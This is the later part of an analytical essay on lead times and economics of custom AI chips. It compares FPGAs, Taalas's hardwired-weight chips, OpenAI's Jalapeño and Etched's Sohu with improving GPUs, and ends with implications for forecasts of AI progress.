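Such agents may have their biggest effect on cost. Taalas needed 24 people to develop the HC1, and an early report put OpenAI's team at 40. If five to ten experts could do similar work, a company might consider a chip for a network that would never have justified a larger team. The company would still have to pay tens of millions of dollars for a tape-out on an advanced process.

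### The schedule with faster design

A project might need 20 months to get from a concept to its first chips, slightly longer than Jalapeño took: five for the specification, nine from first RTL to tape-out, and six for fabrication and packaging. If AI cut the nine months to one, the project would take 12 months and be 1.7x faster. Amdahl's law applies here too, so even cutting the nine months to zero would make the project only 1.8x faster, because the other 11 months would remain.

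The first chips are not yet in use, so the table adds seven months for testing and early production, as in OpenAI's plan for Jalapeño.

| Months | Without the speedup | RTL to tape-out in one month | Specification in one month too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| RTL to tape-out | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabrication and packaging | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **First chips** | 20 | 12 (1.7x) | 8 (2.5x) |
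| Testing and early production | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **First use** | 27 | 19 (1.4x) | 15 (1.8x) |

Cutting the specification stage to a month may be harder than speeding up the RTL work. AI can simulate many possible chips quickly, but someone has to guess how much memory bandwidth the network will need in two years. A faster project might make that guess easier because the team wouldn't have to look as far ahead.

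The figures in the table also apply only if the first version works. Repeating the whole manufacturing process takes about six to eight months, so one serious fault could cancel most or all of the eight months saved in the middle column. If rushing the design raised the chance of such a fault from 30% to 60%, it would add about two months to the wait on average. More thorough checking by AI could instead lower the chance of a fault and save time not counted in the table.

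AI may shorten the testing stage too. OpenAI says its models helped the team design Jalapeño and get the first chips running. Engineers at this stage spend much of their time writing test programs and tracing faults, and AI agents are already good at similar work on software.

### What the factory still has to do

The rest of the wait is for fabrication, packaging and stress tests, which are mostly physical processes. As a rule of thumb, a factory takes one to one and a half days per patterned layer, including time wafers spend queuing. A chip with 80 such layers takes about 11 to 17 weeks to fabricate.

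If paying for priority cut the time to 0.7 days per layer, the 80 layers would still take eight weeks. The designers could also choose an older process with fewer layers, or leave out stacked memory to simplify packaging. Either choice would give up some of the performance the chip was built to provide.

The six-week stress test is also hard to speed up, because it checks what happens over time. But a company willing to gamble on the result can order production chips before the test ends, or even together with the first samples.

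If design took no time and produced no faults, a company that took this risk could have chips made on an advanced process in about 20 weeks, assuming the shortest fabrication time given earlier. Waiting for the stress test would bring the total to 26 weeks, or six months. The company would then have to install the chips in servers and data centres.

Limited production capacity could also lengthen the wait. Futurum Group expects that a shortage of advanced packaging at TSMC may delay Jalapeño more than the design work did, since Google, Meta and others need the same production lines. AI design tools might make that queue longer, because more companies will want a chip made if designing one becomes cheap.

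### Hardware within days?

In 2021, Hatfield-Dodds hoped for hardware as good as a TPU within days of a new network's invention. Design Conductor shows that AI can already produce the layout of a small processor in less than a day. Nobody has shown the same for an accelerator, but given how quickly the models are improving, designing one in days or weeks now seems plausible.

A working chip in days seems far-fetched, because manufacturing alone takes months. On the estimates above, AI could plausibly cut the wait from more than two years to about 15 months, or to around six months if everything went perfectly. Researchers could have suitable hardware within days of inventing a network only if someone had already manufactured that hardware.

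## Can hardware follow a new network without a new chip design?

Manufacturing takes months, but some or all of it can happen before anyone invents the network. An FPGA leaves the factory complete, and its owner can reconfigure its circuits later. A factory can also make most of a chip in advance and add the chip's last layers once the network is ready. A programmable accelerator such as OpenAI's Jalapeño needs only new software. These routes differ in how long the remaining work takes, how much speed they give up and how unusual the new network can be.

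### Rewiring an FPGA

The lookup tables in an FPGA sit in a grid of wires, with electronic switches where the wires meet. Memory cells hold the contents of the tables and the settings of the switches. To make an adder, the owner fills some tables with the right answer for every combination of input bits and sets the switches to connect those tables. A file called a bitstream contains all the table contents and switch settings, and loading it usually takes seconds at most.

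Producing the bitstream takes much longer. Compilation, like ASIC layout, starts from RTL. The software breaks the logic into pieces small enough for one table, picks a table for each piece, finds a free path for every connection and checks that all signals arrive on time. A small circuit may compile in minutes, but one that nearly fills a large FPGA can take many hours because many of its connections need the same wires. If a signal arrives late, the engineer has to change something and compile again.

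Someone also has to write the RTL. The FPGA version of Dally's DNA comparison took two months, but AI agents could shorten this a lot, since Verkor's agent designed a simple processor in 12 hours. For a new kind of circuit, only an FPGA could plausibly be ready within days, as Hatfield-Dodds wants. The original argument was also about FPGAs and how hard it is to design circuits for them.

The flexibility requires many more transistors. An ASIC needs six transistors for a gate that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A six-input lookup table has 64 memory cells of about six transistors each, or nearly 400 transistors, plus the circuit that selects the right cell. One table can replace several gates, but the switches and their memory cells take up even more space than the tables.

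In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose (2007) implemented the same circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs, both with 90-nanometre transistors. For circuits built only from tables and simple storage, the FPGA needed about 35 times the ASIC's area and about 14 times its dynamic power, the power used to switch transistors. Signals took three to four times as long to get through the FPGA circuit.

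A circuit on an FPGA takes 35x the area and has about 3.5x the delay of the same circuit on an ASIC, so an FPGA does roughly 1/120 as much work as an ASIC of the same size. The gap should be smaller for neural networks, because they can use the ready-made multipliers and memories that FPGAs also contain. In Kuon and Rose's tests, using these blocks reduced the area gap to 18x, and they estimated that it could fall below 5x for circuits that use the blocks heavily. At 5x, the FPGA would do about 1/17 as much work as the ASIC. These measurements are old, and newer FPGAs have more of their area in ready-made blocks.

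The energy figure has held up well. In the comparison by Dally and colleagues, the ASIC did 14x as much work per watt as the FPGA on image recognition and 17x as much on DNA comparison. An FPGA should therefore be more energy-efficient than a GPU only if an ASIC would be more than about 14x as efficient as that GPU. On DNA comparison, the ASIC did 64x as much work per watt as the GPU, and the FPGA did 3.8x as much. On image recognition, the ASIC did only 2.1x as much work per watt as the GPU, and the GPU did 6.5x as much as the FPGA.

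Ordinary language models suit FPGAs poorly because they need so much memory bandwidth. Shulin Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the FPGA accelerator FlightLLM and tested it on Llama 2 7B with one user at a time. They reported 6x the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100S GPU and, on a newer FPGA, 1.2x the throughput of an A100. Part of that lead came from compressing the weights more heavily than the GPU software did.

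GPUs have also become faster. A B200 reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 0.8 for the newer of the two FPGA boards. For a network with 4 gigabytes of weights, these speeds limit the B200 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user and the FPGA to 200. Even if the B200 reached only a third of its limit, as Chen's tuned H100 did, it would be more than three times as fast as the FPGA at its limit. The FPGA might still use less energy per token for a single user, since it draws much less power.

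FPGAs do best when data can flow through the whole circuit without using external memory, and when the network uses unusual number formats. Xu and colleagues warn that a poor mapping of the network onto the FPGA leaves parts of the circuit idle. They add that in cloud data centres, the connection to the host computer and the overhead of sharing hardware between customers can account for most of the system's energy use unless the FPGA stays busy. The table-based networks described earlier are tiny, so they don't need external memory. A large network of an equally unusual design would have to be spread over many FPGAs or fetch its weights from external memory.

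### Finishing the chip later

Taalas makes its chips faster to customise by changing only the wiring. According to EE Times' *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed*, the company borrowed ideas from the structured ASICs of the early 2000s. In a structured ASIC, the transistors and most of the wiring are the same for every customer, and the few remaining metal layers determine what the chip does.

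Taalas's HC1 stores its weights in a mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set by the pattern of the metal. Bajic, the company's founder, says a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do the multiplication, but he has not explained how. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that a new model requires changes to two metal layers. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) says the chip has roughly 100 layers in total, and that Taalas's software automatically turns a set of trained weights into a finished design, so nobody has to write new RTL for each model.

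Taalas says it can turn a model's weights into working cards in two months. A rough calculation suggests this is possible only if the factory keeps partly finished wafers in stock. Starting from scratch, 100 layers at one to one and a half days each take 14 to 21 weeks, and packaging and testing add another six, for a total of about five or six months. This agrees with The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’*, which gives six months as the alternative to Taalas's two.

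If packaging and testing take 42 of the roughly 60 days in two months, about 18 days are left to make the new masks and finish the wafers. The factory could add at most 18 layers in that time, so at least 80 would have to be in place already, and the two custom layers would have to be near the top. The HC1 has no stacked memory, so its packaging is simpler than a GPU's, which might leave a little more time.

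### New weights or a new network?

The two-layer method is much better suited to a new set of weights than to a new kind of network. Bajic says Taalas's process can turn "any AI model" into silicon, including a previously unseen one, but "model" can refer to either.

Small changes to Llama 3.1 8B don't need a new chip, because the HC1 stores the model's low-rank adapters and each conversation's cache in rewritable memory.

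Replacing all the weights requires new metal layers. For example, in January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that has the same structure as Llama 3.1 8B but was trained further on answers from DeepSeek R1. Both models do the same calculations in the same order, on matrices of the same size, so this is the easiest case for Taalas's method.

A network with different operations may need a new chip design. Mamba, for example, updates a running summary, and a KAN applies a trained curve to every connection. If the common part of the chip has no circuits for these operations, changing two layers of metal can't add them, because the transistors are already in place. Taalas would have to design and verify a new common base and manufacture every layer. The company has kept the details of its circuits secret, so outsiders can't tell how far a network can depart from Llama before it needs a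 new base. A transformer with a few more layers might not need one.

The cost also favours established networks. Paresh Kharya, a vice president at Taalas, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100x as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. The ratio would not hold for a team that had spent $100,000 on testing a new network, because the masks alone cost far more than $1,000.

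### Has Taalas done it twice?

The second model is the first test of the two-month claim, because Taalas also had to design the common base for the first HC1. In February 2026, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the same HC1 platform to reach the company's laboratory that spring and its online service shortly afterwards. A much larger model on the second-generation HC2 platform was to follow in winter.

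The Next Platform reported a slightly different plan, which called for a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 by summer, though Meta never released a version of that size. In August, Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas That Hardwires AI Models* still described the chip as supporting a small version of Llama 3.1, with chips for larger models in development. The second model does not seem to have shipped on schedule.

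A delay would not prove the two-month figure wrong. Taalas may have chosen its model late, or had trouble with the software for linking the several HC1 chips that a model of more than 8 billion weights would need. But the figure remains a company claim without a public demonstration. Futurum, which advises technology companies, writes that Taalas has "proved it ships silicon in two months", yet later in the same analysis lists the figure among those that need production validation.

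AMD (2026) said in August, when it agreed to buy Taalas, that it would use Taalas's technology in its accelerators and in systems that combine the technology with Instinct GPUs. The purchase closed on November 17. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

AMD may not keep selling chips that run a single model. Futurum expects the Taalas team to adapt AMD's chips for large customers instead, perhaps by hardwiring one section of a GPU and leaving the rest programmable. Such a chip could run other networks too, but it would be more complex than the HC1, and a GPU's stacked memory and complicated packaging would make a two-month turnaround harder. AMD owns Xilinx, the FPGA maker it bought in 2022, so it now has the technology for a range of compromises between fixed and flexible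 hardware.

### New software for a finished accelerator

Jalapeño was designed for language models in general. Shan and colleagues called it a "general chip" within language-model inference and were surprised that OpenAI had not specialised it further for one part of that work. Jalapeño can therefore run a new model with new kernels, without a new chip design.

OpenAI used AI-written kernels to get three models outside its original plan running fast on Jalapeño chips in two months, the same time that Taalas quotes for making a new chip. But software is quicker to correct than a chip, and the Jalapeño chips can go back to running another model the next day.

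For selected attention and mixture-of-experts parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels were 1.5x to 1.8x faster than existing ones by human experts. OpenAI did not publish the effect on the whole model, but if these parts took up half of its running time, it would run 1.2x to 1.3x faster.

The result is also relevant to other private chips, because AI models have seen almost no code for any of them. OpenAI's engineers reduced this problem by making Jalapeño predictable. A program specifies where data is stored, when the cores send data to each other and when they wait. The engineers could also give the AI model full documentation and real chips to test its code on, as any company with its own accelerator could.

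But the experiment did not involve a very different network. The three models OpenAI benchmarked are all mixture-of-experts transformers, and Kimi K2.5 has much the same structure as DeepSeek R1. Those two models use different attention from GPT-OSS, so the work was more than a change of settings, but all three spend most of their time on operations that Jalapeño's designers had planned for.

Mamba would be a better test, and Jalapeño might pass it. Its vector unit can do the multiplications and additions in Mamba's scan, and careful data placement could keep the scan's running summary in on-chip memory. Spiking and graph networks look much harder to support because a programmer can't plan all their scattered data movements in advance.

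Xu and colleagues describe similar problems on other accelerators. Chips that multiply matrices lose some of their energy advantage when a network's matrices have unexpected shapes. If the sizes change from one input to the next, the software may have to pad the matrices with zeros or recompile the program. If the chip doesn't support an operation, the host CPU has to do it, which also means moving the data there and back.

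Even a small amount of such work can cancel the accelerator's advantage. Suppose an accelerator does 90% of a network's work 5x faster than a GPU, and a CPU does the other 10% at a tenth of the GPU's speed. If the GPU alone takes 1 second, the accelerator takes 0.9/5 = 0.18 seconds and the CPU takes 0.1 × 10 = 1 second. The total is 1.18 seconds, which is 18% longer than the GPU alone.

Etched, the startup behind the transformer-only chip Sohu, exaggerates what specialisation could gain when it argues that flexibility wastes most of a GPU. It estimates that the matrix multipliers in an H100 use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%, and says that a chip for many kinds of network can't do much better. The arithmetic is right, but many of the other transistors store or move data, and a transformer needs them too. More multipliers also don't help when memory limits the chip's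 speed. Jalapeño, which leaves out everything unrelated to language models, gained only 1.5x to 1.9x over Blackwell in peak throughput per kilowatt.

### What a shorter wait costs

The faster routes either give up much of the benefit of a custom chip or accept only a narrow range of networks.

| Route | Lead time | What it gives up | Which new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kernels for an existing accelerator | Days to about two months | Circuits designed for the network | Those built from operations the chip does well |
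| FPGA | Days to months for the design, then hours to compile | About 14x in energy and 3x to 4x in circuit speed, compared with an ASIC | Almost any that fit |
| New metal layers on a Taalas chip | Two months, according to Taalas | Some accuracy on the HC1, and the ability to switch models | The same network with new weights, perhaps close relatives |
| New chip | About 27 months, or perhaps 15 with AI | Nothing in principle | Any |

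An FPGA's usefulness as a stopgap depends on how poorly the network suits a GPU. If an ASIC would do 50x as much work per watt as a GPU, an FPGA should do about 3.6x as much as the GPU, and it could be running two years before the ASIC. If the ASIC's advantage would be only 5x, the FPGA would do about a third as much work per watt as the GPU, and researchers would be better off writing GPU kernels.

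An FPGA could also provide evidence that an unusual network is worth building a chip for. It can show that a circuit works, and measurements on it give a rough idea of how much an ASIC would gain. But investors would also want to know whether a much larger version of the network still works well. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and FPGAs are short of both.

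## When is a custom chip still worth having by the time it arrives?

GPUs keep improving while engineers design and manufacture a custom chip, so the chip arrives with a smaller lead than it had on paper. If it would be S times as good as today's GPUs, GPUs improve by a factor of g each year, and the wait is T years, then:

advantage on arrival = S / g^T

Suppose GPUs improve by 40% a year (g = 1.4) and the chip takes 18 months to arrive. By then, GPUs will be about 1.66 times as good as today's (1.4^1.5), so a 10x advantage over today's GPUs will shrink to about 6x, and a 2x advantage to about 1.2x.

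S describes the finished chip, so it should include any progress in memory or transistors that the designers can plan for, such as Jalapeño's newer memory.

### How fast GPUs improve

The real rate is a little above 40% a year. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, shows that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth also works out to 49% a year over a longer period, since Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out about nine years earlier.

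The table applies this rate to the three waits estimated earlier: 27 months at the current pace, 15 months with much faster design, and 6 months if everything went perfectly.

| Wait | 2x chip | 10x chip | 100x chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6x | 8.2x | 82x |
| 15 months | 1.2x | 6.1x | 61x |
| 27 months | 0.8x | 4.1x | 41x |

If competing hardware improves by 49% a year, a 2x lead lasts 1.7 years, so a 2x chip that takes 27 months is already behind when it arrives. A 10x lead lasts 5.8 years, and the same wait uses up more than a third of that time.

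Timing also matters, because GPUs improve in spurts. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Over 18 months, a custom chip's 10x lead would have shrunk to 9.2x at the slow rate and to 3.5x at the fast one.

These growth rates come from peak speeds on data sheets. Real gains in inference can be much larger, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Each unit of raw computing power therefore did about 1.8x as much of this work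 as a year before. If performance per dollar also rose by 49% that year, g for AI agents was about 2.6, and an 18-month wait would cut a 10x lead to 2.4x. This is a rough estimate from a single year, and growth that year was probably unusually fast.

A custom chip can be worth building even if it is no faster than a GPU, because Nvidia charges far more for a GPU than it costs to make. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5x the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. That comparison uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and the price customers pay Nvidia for the GB300. Part of the TPU's advantage therefore comes from Nvidia's profit, which a company that designs its own chip can avoid paying.

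### How many chips justify a design?

A custom chip also has to earn back its design cost before people stop using the network. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out how many chips that takes. They compare computers with electric motors. In the 1910s, one company sold a home motor that could power a variety of appliances, but motors' performance per dollar improved slowly, and manufacturers eventually put a different kind in each appliance. General-purpose chips, by contrast, improved so quickly that a specialised chip's lead rarely lasted long enough to recover its design cost.

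A specialised chip costs more because its design cost is spread over fewer chips. For the price of one, a user could buy a general chip now and replace it with better ones over the next T years. The specialised chip is the better choice if its speedup is at least as high as the average performance of those general chips, relative to the first one:

speedup needed = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

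T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κ × N))

Here λ is the yearly improvement in general chips, and m is how many years a user keeps each one. F is the cost of designing the specialised chip, κ is the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialised chips. The 2 is there because fixed costs such as design make up about half the cost of a general chip, according to Thompson and Spanuth's analysis of Intel's accounts. They set m at four years, F at $30 million and κ at $50.

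If a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, design adds about $180 to the $50 cost of each, for a total of $230. A general chip costs $100, so the same money would buy 2.3 of them, or 9.2 years' worth if each is used for four years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over those 9.2 years is about 10 times that of the first one. A specialised chip that is 10 times as fast as the first general chip would therefore just break even.

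The first two columns of figures below come from Thompson and Spanuth. The last two extend their model to a network that people stop using after two years, while general chips improve by 49% a year.

| Speedup | Chips needed at 8% a year | Chips needed at 48% a year | Dropped after two years, chip ready at once | Dropped after two years, chip ready after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 15,000 | 83,000 | 133,000 | 284,000 |
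| 10x | 27,000 | 167,000 | 343,000 | never pays |
| 2x | 81,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,100,000 | never pays |

Annual improvement in general-purpose chips slowed from 48% in 2000–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, so Thompson and Spanuth expected more users to switch to specialised chips. AI chips are now improving by 49% a year. A custom chip competing with GPUs today is therefore in much the same position as one competing with CPUs in 2000–2004, when specialisation was rarely worthwhile.

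The published figures also assume that the specialised chip stays useful for all T years. That means 9.2 years in the example above, and 46 years for a 10x chip in the 8% column, which is far longer than anyone keeps a chip. If people drop the network after two years, the specialised chip becomes useless, while general chips can run whatever replaces it. A 10x chip that is ready the day the network is invented then needs about twice the volume to break even. One that arrives 18 months later has only six months of useful life and never breaks even, however many the company makes.

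An AI chip costs much more than $50 to make, but only the ratio of design cost to manufacturing cost affects the required volumes. With a $500 million design and an assumed $5,000 to make each chip, all the required volumes fall to a sixth. A 10x chip with two years of use would then need about 57,000 units. OpenAI's planned gigawatt of Jalapeño chips could be more than a million units, so a large AI company's main workload can easily reach the required volume. A network that only a few research groups use would struggle to. A cloud company could pool the groups' demand by paying for the chip and renting it out, but it would have to believe the demand would last.

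Uncertainty about demand raises the requirement further. If there is a 50% chance that nobody wants the network by the time the chip arrives, the chip's expected output halves, so a 10x chip has to be judged as if it were a 5x one.

Thompson and Spanuth also estimate that rewriting software costs $11 per line of code. A program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of designing an AI chip. The rewriting cost discourages users from switching in either direction, so those who have moved to a specialised chip tend to stay with it. AI-written kernels should reduce this cost.

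### Who pays for a chip for an unproven network?

Few investors will pay for a chip before someone has shown that a new network works at scale, but showing that may require the chip. Suppose a convincing test of the network would cost $10 million on hardware built for it. If GPUs are 5x less efficient, the test costs $50 million on them, which a large AI company could afford. If they are 50x less efficient, it costs $500 million, as much as designing an ambitious chip. The problem is worst for the networks that would gain most from a chip, and it reinforces the hardware lottery.

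Elad Alon, chief executive of the chip company Blue Cheetah, argued that the more a chip design builds in today's methods, the more likely it is to "miss the wave". The argument appeared in Semiconductor Engineering's *When To Expect Domain-Specific AI Chips*, written about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Alon also pointed out that a startup without a large enough existing market has to predict what future markets will need.

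Russell Klein of Siemens argued for specialising anyway. A maker of general accelerators has to support any network someone might invent. A company with one application can leave out most of that support and stay ahead until its competitors have custom chips of their own. Klein expected a new algorithm to appear within another 18 months, but that matters less to a company whose application already works.

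Some investors pay before the proof exists. Extropic sent its Z1 chip to the factory when its evidence came from results on tiny images and estimates for a small language model. Cheaper design would make such bets easier. If a chip for the network in the example cost $30 million, the amount Taalas spent on the HC1, the chip and the test together would cost $40 million instead of the $500 million needed on GPUs. A team could also test a smaller version of the network and extrapolate, though sceptics may doubt the trend will continue.

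### Etched's bet on transformers

Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu founded Etched in 2022, betting that transformers would take over AI. When Etched announced its Sohu chip in June 2024, it said the chip could not run CNNs, recurrent networks, the recommendation models behind Instagram ads or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. In return, Etched promised more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B, and a chip ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200.

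Transformers did remain dominant, and investors have rewarded Etched. The company was worth $10.3 billion in July 2026, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026). Less than a month later it was worth $21 billion, according to Deutscher's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports that Etched shipped its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street and has more than $1 billion in customer contracts. Jane Street tested the hardware before using it, which is a good sign, but it is not an independent judge because it also led the latest funding round. At the end of June, Etched had released no third-party benchmark results, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments*.

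The first shipment came 25 months after the announcement. With GPUs improving by 49% a year, a 10x lead in June 2024 would have shrunk to 4.4x by then, even if the original claim was right.

Etched may also have ended up with a less specialised chip than it announced. Converge Digest still calls it a transformer chip but reports Etched's claim that the systems run Mamba as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. Mamba is a recurrent network, a type that the 2024 announcement ruled out. Either the design changed or it was always more flexible than the company suggested. Etched now emphasises running its circuits at low voltage and sharing memory across a cluster, which could also benefit networks other than transformers.

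OpenAI chose a more general design for Jalapeño, which let the team add three unplanned models by writing only new software. A more general chip is somewhat slower but can stay useful for longer. For example, a narrow chip that does the work of five GPUs for one year does less work in total than a general chip that does the work of two GPUs for four years.

Both companies bet on a network design that was already years old, so neither case shows that investors would fund a chip for a new one.

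### What lead time means for forecasts of AI progress

Some researchers who study whether AI could accelerate its own development distinguish three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chip technology, or, with robots, build more chips and chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delay, because its results arrive as soon as a company trains a new model, while chip production has the longest, because new factories take years to build. The researchers think AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that software alone will then more likely than not produce accelerating progress.

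They estimate that, before reaching physical limits, better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10 trillion, better chip technology (transistors, factory equipment and designs) by another million, and more production by another 100,000. A custom chip with a 10x advantage would therefore supply one of the six factors of ten available from chip technology. The source of the acceleration also affects who holds power. Acceleration through software alone would favour whoever already owns the chips and the algorithms, while acceleration through new chip technology would also involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

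Fast software progress would make custom chips riskier, and would affect general accelerators less. If AI researchers, human or artificial, invent a better network every few months, a chip designed around one network could be obsolete well before it arrives.

A new chip can spread quickly once it arrives. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. At that steady rate, 60% of all AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A new design could therefore make up much of the total within a year or two, if factories could make enough chips. Data centres need not add further delay, because a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build and work on it can start before the chip is finished.

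People also disagree about whether the first human-level AI would run on ordinary chips or on an ASIC made for its algorithm. Some argue that almost any useful algorithm would run much better, perhaps 10x, on an ASIC tailored to it. They think developers would use ordinary chips only if the algorithm needed little enough computing power to run on them and something prevented a custom chip. A treaty could do that, or the algorithm could be so new that human-level AI arrives before the one to two years needed for an ASIC. They consider such a sudden arrival unlikely but possible. They add that an algorithm might need so little computing power that nobody would bother with an ASIC.

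Critics argue that ASICs help much less with programs that make many unpredictable decisions. Some cryptocurrencies use calculations designed to resist ASICs, and after more than five years, with a lot of money at stake, the best ASICs for them were typically only about 3x better than ordinary chips. A 3x lead over GPUs would shrink to 1.2x after a 27-month wait. But people chose those calculations specifically to defeat ASICs, whereas algorithms for human-level AI probably involve a lot of work that a chip can do in parallel.

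Going by the schedules of real AI chips, the wait for an ASIC is about 27 months, longer than the one to two years assumed in the debate. This weakens one part of the case for ASICs, because a sudden new algorithm would have more time to reach human level on existing hardware. If AI design tools cut the wait to 15 months, it would fall within the assumed range.

*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* describes a case where an existing chip could matter more than a new one. Today's training runs divide the work among many GPUs. A new method might need millions or billions of small sequential steps, so extra GPUs would only slow it down. The best hardware would then be a single very fast chip like the one made by Cerebras. If that chip were 50x faster per step than a GPU, a training run that took the chip's owner six months would take a competitor with GPUs 25 years.

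The 50x figure is only an illustration. As evidence that Cerebras's chip is fast, the essay cites the company's claim that the chip solved a type of equation over 200x faster per step than a cluster of CPUs, but the times given, about 2,000 microseconds for the cluster and 28 for the chip, imply a speedup of about 71x. Competitors also wouldn't wait 25 years. If they could design and deploy a similar chip in 27 months, they would finish about 27 months after the leader, which would still be a very long lead in AI.

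The essay puts the chance of such a shift below 25% but suggests that a company spending $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million on insurance. It could buy options on future Cerebras chips, which would give it the right to the hardware if the shift happened. Cerebras already makes these chips, so the buyer would have to wait for delivery but not for a new design.
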